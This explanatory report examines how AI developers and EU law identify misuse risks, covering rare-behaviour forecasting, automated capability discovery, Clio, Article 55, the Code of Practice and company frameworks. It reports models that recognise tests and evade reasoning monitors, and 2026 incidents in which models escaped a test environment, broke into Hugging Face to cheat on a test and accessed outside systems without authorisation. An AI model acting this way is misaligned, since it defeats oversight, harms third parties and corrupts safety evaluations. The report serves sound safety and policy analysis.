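Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close the model comes to failing. A request that a model refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The paper measures this probability for every request in a sample and uses the ten highest values to forecast how often the most effective request in a much larger set would succeed.

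Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of requests to make the forecast.

In an invented example, the most effective of 100 requests works once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line through these two points, the exponent will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests.

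| Number of different requests | Chance that the most effective one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

A developer that tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see no failures, yet the forecast would indicate that somebody is likely to find a request that works fairly often.

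Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the requests instead of only the extremes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast with that margin is much more informative than knowing only that the model refused every request in a test.

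Most of these forecasts concerned the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their sample, while real services handle billions of requests. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source and assumed that attackers do not adjust their requests to the model's answers.

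Testers must name a behaviour before they can use the method, because nobody can measure how close a model comes to doing something they have not thought of. The method weakens the fifth premise for dangers a developer has already identified, since the developer can get a warning before the first failure, but it does not identify new ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Every method so far assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

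Kaur points out that this limits what any number of trials can establish, because a single decision by the model can affect all of them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising a test and behaving well in every trial. A million clean trials could not reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by more than a factor of ten, since a dangerous model would pass at least one time in ten. Testers could raise this limit by making the test harder to recognise, but not by adding prompts.

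When a model recognises that it is being tested, this weakens the evidence from a failed safety test much less than the evidence from a passed one. A model that realises Zero Energy is a simulation and breaks in anyway still has the skill to break in. Testers can also make an ability harder to hide by training the model on the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Recognition is the biggest problem for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model that refuses when it detects a test might comply with an attacker in real use.

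### Expert probing

Developers can look for dangers that are not on a list by asking experts to explore a model freely. Ziosi and colleagues describe open-ended consultation with experts as an alternative to working from documented risks, though they consider frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. An expert can follow up a strange answer with another question, which a fixed test cannot do. Sometimes a question about misuse is enough to reveal a danger, as it was for the scientists behind MegaSyn.

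It is hard to tell how much such a search has covered. Kaur counts a hundred questions from one expert, each prompted by the last answer, as a single trial. Experts also tend to search the fields they know, so they can miss routes that cross fields, such as the mix of programming and biology in Anthropic's first biology case.

Good records can reduce the first of these problems. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that an organisation's risk register, which lists the risks it has found, also record the scope, assumptions and methods of the search. A later team could then see which fields nobody had examined.

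### Automated discovery

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model to explore what another can do. The first model, which they call the scientist, invents tasks for the second, the subject, and writes code to score its answers. The scientist is given a sample of earlier tasks, adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance, and discards proposed tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

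With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Survey respondents judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, but less so for very difficult tasks.

About 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o could do. This figure is not a true Good–Turing estimate, though it resembles one, because the scientist was trying to be original and its proposals were not a random sample. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over as scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many in unusual areas that GPT-4o had not explored as scientist. The list of tasks depended on the scientist as well as the model being tested, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several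 scientists.

The experiments covered only text tasks with a single exchange. They would have missed Mythos Preview's network attacks, which take many steps and require tools. Automatic scoring was also least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a dangerous new skill might well appear. A newer model could reduce both problems. But the method produces only a list of capabilities, and someone still has to notice that a harmless-looking skill could contribute to misuse.

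### Grouping real usage

Users try many things that no tester would think of, and the provider of a closed model can learn from what they try. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to do this. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysts can browse the result without deciding in advance what to look for. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy.

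Clio found a network of accounts that were using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were requesting keywords on the same topic. Clio also exposed people who resold access to Claude, and errors in Anthropic's safety filters, which had flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters as harmful and missed translations of sexually explicit text. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, the company ran Clio on the new activity because it could not anticipate every risk. The misuse that Tamkin and colleagues describe is mostly spam, explicit content and political campaigning. Their results show that Clio can find unexpected patterns, but do not show that it can find an unexpected route to a catastrophe.

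The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups were investigating subjects such as productivity and how people work with AI, but some of the resulting categories revealed prohibited uses. Anthropic shared most of these categories with the researchers but withheld details of how users had evaded its safeguards.

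To protect privacy, researchers in the pilot saw only the categories and not the conversations, which made errors hard to catch. Some questions that had worked well in tests on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's own safety staff can look more closely, since authorised reviewers may read flagged conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If one conversation in 100 million belongs to someone planning a biological attack, a random sample of a million conversations has a 1% chance of including it. Even if the sample did include it, Clio would have no similar conversations to group it with. A user who spreads the work across several companies' models would be even harder to find, and if someone runs a downloaded model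 on their own computer, its developer has no conversations to study.

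## How laws and companies choose which risks to assess

Testing and monitoring can reveal more misuse risks but can't show that all of them have been found, so somebody has to decide which risks a developer must look for and how thoroughly. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duty to assess risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet it. Companies decide much of the rest in their own safety frameworks.

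### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 applies only to providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them.

The first two duties matter most for identification. Under *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, providers must use standardised, state-of-the-art methods and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to identify and reduce systemic risks. The second duty covers "possible" systemic risks and their sources, whether they come from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it.

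This wording is broad enough to include risks that nobody has named, but it doesn't specify how much searching a provider must do. The legislators also expected the search to be unfinished at release. Recital 111, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, states that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market". The legislators therefore accepted much of the argument's first premise and imposed duties that continue for as long as the model is available.

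CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about what providers have to do in practice. The Code of Practice is meant to spell this out. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and public bodies. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying.

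According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with systemic risk.

### Four named risks

Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever its own research suggests:

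- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as a model that breaks into networks or helps someone else to do so;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour by deceptive or exploitative means on a large scale.

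Three of the four risks are mainly misuse risks. The exception is loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user. With a fixed list, a provider whose customers mostly write marketing copy still has to assess cyber offence. A list is less useful for anticipating how a risk will develop. Cyber offence was on everyone's lists before Claude Mythos Preview, but the model's skill at developing exploits still came sooner than the trend suggested.

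### The process for finding other risks

The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises each measure. A hypothetical risk outside the obvious categories is that a criminal gang could use thousands of AI agents to file false claims for government benefits, each with a convincing history and supporting documents.

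Before releasing a model, the provider writes a safety and security framework. Its purpose, according to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable". The framework must include trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute or new tools, for lighter tests during the model's life. It must also include a forecast of when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far.

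The provider then lists risks that the model could pose. It draws on general research, its knowledge of the model and similar ones, incident reports, and any risks that the AI Office or its scientific advisers have pointed out. The provider would list the false claims if, for example, a benefits agency had already reported a smaller fraud of this kind. If nobody had seen or imagined such a fraud, the provider would probably leave the claims out.

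For each entry, the provider examines the nature of the risk and its sources, which include capabilities, propensities and affordances. Here the capability is writing consistent false documents, the propensity is complying with requests for them, and the affordance is access to the government's website. The provider uses this analysis to decide whether the risk is systemic. A small fraud would not qualify, but one that emptied a national benefits fund might.

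The provider then writes scenarios that describe how a risk could turn into harm. One scenario might involve a gang that has bought 50,000 stolen identities, and another might involve an official who sells access from inside the agency. The provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. This freedom is unavoidable, since even the simplified count of misuse routes given earlier came to 34,200. But it means that two providers could follow the same measure and write scenarios that cover very different routes.

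The provider then analyses the risks by collecting information from published research, past incidents and experts, and by evaluating the model with methods such as benchmarks, red teaming and studies of human uplift. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody specified beforehand. For the false claims, testers could build a copy of the government website and see how many applications get through. The provider uses the results and the scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

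Open-ended testing is part of analysis, which comes after the provider has compiled its inventory of risks. A surprising result can still lead the provider to add a risk to the inventory, because the provider has to take information about the model into account, but only if someone recognises the result's importance and returns to the earlier step. A provider that treats the measures as a checklist could finish the inventory and then use all its testing time on the risks already in it.

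Before releasing a model, the provider compares its risk estimates with levels that it defined in advance. It must leave a safety margin for capabilities that emerge after testing, for tests that failed to show the model's full capabilities, and for safeguards that someone might evade. These reasons for a margin correspond closely to the problems of adaptation and elicitation. However, the margins apply only to risks that the provider has identified. According to CSET, all identified risks must be at an acceptable level before release, so a provider that finds fewer risks has fewer conditions to meet. The AI Office can counter this incentive by questioning the provider's report on the model, which must document how the provider searched for risks.

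Providers keep looking for risks after release. They can collect reports from users, pay outsiders to find flaws, and watch software repositories and social media for new uses. They also have to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including ones with few safeguards. A provider with usage records might notice hundreds of accounts asking the model to write similar benefit claims. If it had published the model's weights, it would depend more on public signs, such as someone posting a tool for filing such claims.

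Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories should use at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler ones. Given the limits of testing, few frontier developers could rely on that exception for a broad risk such as cyber offence. It is more useful for narrow questions. For instance, a provider might show that a model that can't process images won't help anyone interpret microscope pictures, although a new tool could change that.

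Outsiders see little of this process, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies have good reasons to keep detailed attack scenarios private. Withholding the names of the broad fields they searched is harder to justify, because publishing those names would help outside experts notice what was missing.

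### How company frameworks narrow the field

Companies had begun writing their own frameworks before the Code existed, many of them after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. These documents typically concentrate on a few dangers and explain what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's framework of February 2025 has four similar criteria, with "catastrophic" in place of "severe" and no separate test for measurability.

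The table sets out OpenAI's five criteria. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the company.

| Criterion | What it requires | A risk that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe a causal path from the model to the harm | A danger that testers suspect from odd behaviour but can't explain |
| Measurable | Tests can track the capability behind the harm | A gradual loss of trust in genuine documents |
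| Severe | The harm would be very large | Copying a small studio's game |
| Net new | People could not cause the same harm without frontier AI | Ordinary phishing by email |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or nobody can repair it | Fraud that banks can detect and refund |

A risk has to pass all five tests. The false benefit claims could be plausible, measurable, severe and new, but still fail the last test if the government could stop payments and recover most of the money. A provider could therefore include this risk in its inventory under the Code but not cover it in its own framework.

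Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends on the tools available to the company as well as on the harm. OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. This requirement excludes harms that build up across society and that no test of a single model would reveal. It can also exclude a capability so new that nobody has written a test for it. The first premise concerns this kind of capability, which may be just as dangerous before a test exists as after.

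The measurability criterion is sensible because a company can't promise to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold if it can't tell when that happens. A framework full of unmeasurable dangers would consist mostly of vague promises. But the criterion becomes a problem if the company also uses it to decide which dangers to look for. OpenAI partly avoided this in 2025 by keeping a second group of "research categories" for dangers that might be severe but did not yet pass the tests.

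In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked and left it to other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must still assess part of the risk it removed from its own framework.

Requiring risks to be "net new" can also shrink the list over time. If a company compares each model with tools that already include AI, each release appears to add less risk, as with the repeated 30% gains in the earlier example of marginal risk. OpenAI's version avoids this by comparing frontier AI with what people could do without it.

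### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed scoring of these frameworks. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored twelve companies on each. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement, so readers can check individual judgements.

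Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion, was 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

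To assess risk identification, Stelling and colleagues scored how companies classify known risks, search for unknown ones, and model how a risk leads to harm. Most companies scored near zero on the search for unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on fixed categories, such as cyber offence and weapons, and described no process for detecting new kinds of threat.

Companies could triple the median governance score by copying each other, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint risk officers and run audits. Copying would also raise scores for risk identification, but even a company that combined the best practices of all the others would score under half. This suggests that either the best methods for finding unknown risks are still immature or no company has yet been willing to commit to them in writing.

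The scores cover only written commitments, so a company with a low score may still be looking for risks. Anthropic's Clio, for example, can reveal unexpected uses whether or not a framework commits the company to running it. Stelling and colleagues also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, but newer versions are not always stronger. The researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

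Regulators increasingly rely on companies' written commitments. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This could discourage broad promises, because a company can more easily show that it tested for three named dangers than that it searched well enough for unknown ones. Requiring a minimum search from everyone, as the Code does for signatories, reduces the disadvantage for companies that promise to search.

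Someone inside the company also needs the authority to object that a list of risks is too short. The Code divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

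### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission's AI Office had no power to enforce them. It relied on information from providers and on technical discussions, which the Commission still calls its first tool of choice. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

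The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, and that the rules apply to any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported a team of 36 in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a figure of 40 for everyone in the office working on AI safety. The figures probably count different groups, but either number is too small for the staff to repeat every provider's search for risks. They have to read what providers submit and choose where to look more closely.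 A risk that a provider left out of its inventory is especially easy to miss in this kind of review.

Sources disagree about when the AI Office first used its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this date. It reported on 26 August that the first requests had gone out that week, citing Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

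*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead places the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, when Virkkunen spoke about requests in two speeches and Euronews named the two companies. The subjects she listed then (security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use) closely match those she had described in August. The October reports may therefore concern the same requests, although the AI Office could have sent the two companies a second set. Either way, the first requests under the new powers date from August.

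The August requests went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

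The requests can help identify risks, since outside evaluation and monitoring are both ways to find ones that a developer missed. But a regulator can check whether a company monitors use much more easily than whether its list of risks is broad enough. To judge the list, the AI Office would need its own view of which risks belong on it.

### The dispute over laboratory incidents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of when the duty to look for risks begins. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. According to Stan, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during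 testing.

These incidents involved loss of control rather than misuse, since nobody asked the models to attack those organisations. They are relevant here because developers discover many capabilities during testing. If the law applies only from release, a company has no legal duty to look for dangers while it is testing a model.

The EU AI Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the resulting disagreement between lawyers and the European Commission. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry argued that the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing, and that its drafters had not anticipated agents escaping from a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch"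 to treat an escaped agent as a product put into service.

A Commission official took a different view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The official accepted that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI incident had affected Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

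The text gives each side some support. The exemption is explicit and covers the models themselves, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the development of a model with systemic risk as well as from its use. One way to reconcile the two is to hold a provider responsible for how it developed a model it later sold, but not for an experiment that stayed in the laboratory. That reading would cover the summer incidents only if the models involved reached the market, and it would not cover dangerous models that companies keep for internal use.

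The Commission's reading also has a practical weakness. If the Act applies only after a model has escaped and caused harm in the EU, a company learns of its duty to assess the risk too late to fulfil it. Companies that sign the Code agree to test models at several points before release, which reduces the problem, but the Code is a guide to complying with the Act and can't extend it.

Virkkunen maintained in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. In early December, Stanciuc cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January.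 Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still studying the replies.

### Comparing biological assessments

Even where the duty is clear, the AI Office has trouble judging whether a provider has met it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that providers have wide discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so a regulator can't easily compare the results.

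Using the invented uplift figures from earlier, a provider that compared its model with the internet would report that the model tripled novices' success. A competitor with an identical model could compare it with an earlier model instead and report an increase of only a third. GovAI therefore recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift.

GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the ordinary public release and less consistently cover other settings, such as programmes that give vetted users a version with fewer safeguards. These programmes should be assessed separately because vetted users are more likely to be trained scientists than novices. The third problem is that the AI Office has little information about how providers monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings before or after release.

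The report makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include standard reporting, the assessment of trusted access, monitoring after release, tests of how well safeguards resist misuse, and a named response for each capability threshold. Naming these responses would let the AI Office check whether a company did what it had promised when a model crossed a threshold.

Standardising risk assessments would make it easier to see when one provider had tested less than another. It could also lead every provider to miss the same risks, since companies tend to focus on whatever a regulator compares. A common format for known risks would work best if providers also had to describe, in their own way, what else they looked for.

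### Governing without a complete list

All these procedures are based on the assumption that finding more risks makes people safer. Some critics accept that the list of risks will always be incomplete but doubt that this matters much. Nobody has listed every way to misuse a computer, yet governments regulate computer crime. The law forbids breaking into a system by any method, and software companies fix flaws as they are discovered.

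The Chemical Weapons Convention offers an even closer comparison. Its lists of dangerous substances determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check, but its ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. If someone made one of the new molecules that MegaSyn proposed and intended to use it as a weapon, the treaty would forbid it even if no official had heard of the substance.

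These examples show that a prohibition can cover every route without describing any of them. Such a prohibition is less helpful to a developer who has to build a safeguard. A court can judge a person's intention after the event, but a filter has to block or allow a question within seconds, and its designers need examples of what to block. For much the same reason, inspectors under the chemical treaty rely on lists in their daily work.

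The developer would do better to defend the steps that many routes share. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence generally needs DNA, and many people order it from companies that make it to specification. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so they can block routes that no AI developer has listed.

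How well this defence works depends on how the attacker chooses a supplier. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, a random order has a 95% chance of being checked. An attacker who knows which supplier doesn't screen has no chance of being caught this way. Attackers can also bypass the suppliers by using a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. Governments can address both gaps by requiring all suppliers and machine makers to screen, but they have to notice the gaps first.

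The same is true of bottlenecks in general. To know that most dangerous routes share a step, someone has to trace many routes and look for ones that avoid it. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's second case probably had access to virus samples already and so would not have needed to order the virus's DNA. Someone also has to work out which sequences screening software should flag, and a model could help design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a rather different sequence. Defending bottlenecks therefore shortens the list of things to identify, because a few barriers can block thousands of routes, but people still have to identify the risks.

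In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that society has neglected resilience more than any other defence against the risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand a harm, contain it and recover. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack on its computers without knowing how the attackers got in. Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate.

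Resilience is attractive because it protects against surprises, including ones unrelated to AI. Tse and colleagues include it in their risk framework as one of four factors that determine the likelihood and severity of harm, along with the setting where people use a model, the source of the threat and the model's capability. On this view, a model too dangerous to release into a poorly prepared society might be acceptable in a better prepared one. But a model with public weights is available in both, so a developer who relied on the preparations of rich countries would leave other countries exposed.

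Some harms also spread faster than people can respond. Suppose that an engineered virus infects one person, cases double every four days and nothing slows the spread. If a vaccine takes 100 days to develop, which would be very fast, there is time for 25 doublings:

2²⁵ ≈ 33.6 million cases

In reality, people would change their behaviour and governments would impose restrictions, so growth would slow. The calculation still shows why early detection and stocks of protective equipment matter, and why they may not be enough. The case for relying on resilience is much stronger for fraud and many cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a company can often repair a software flaw within days, while deaths in the first months of a pandemic can't be undone.

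Repair also depends on whether the developer still controls the model. If someone discovers a new misuse route for a closed model, the provider can block it for every user the same day. Tse and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. After releasing the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but this helps only if people adopt it, and an attacker has no reason to.

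Public weights can also strengthen resilience. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own computers to look for flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few companies. This benefit is greatest in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws and then repair them. In biology, a defender who learns about a new threat still has to develop, test and distribute a treatment. A developer that plans to publish the weights of a model with strong biological skills therefore has to do more of its search for risks before release, because it can do little about much of what it learns afterwards.
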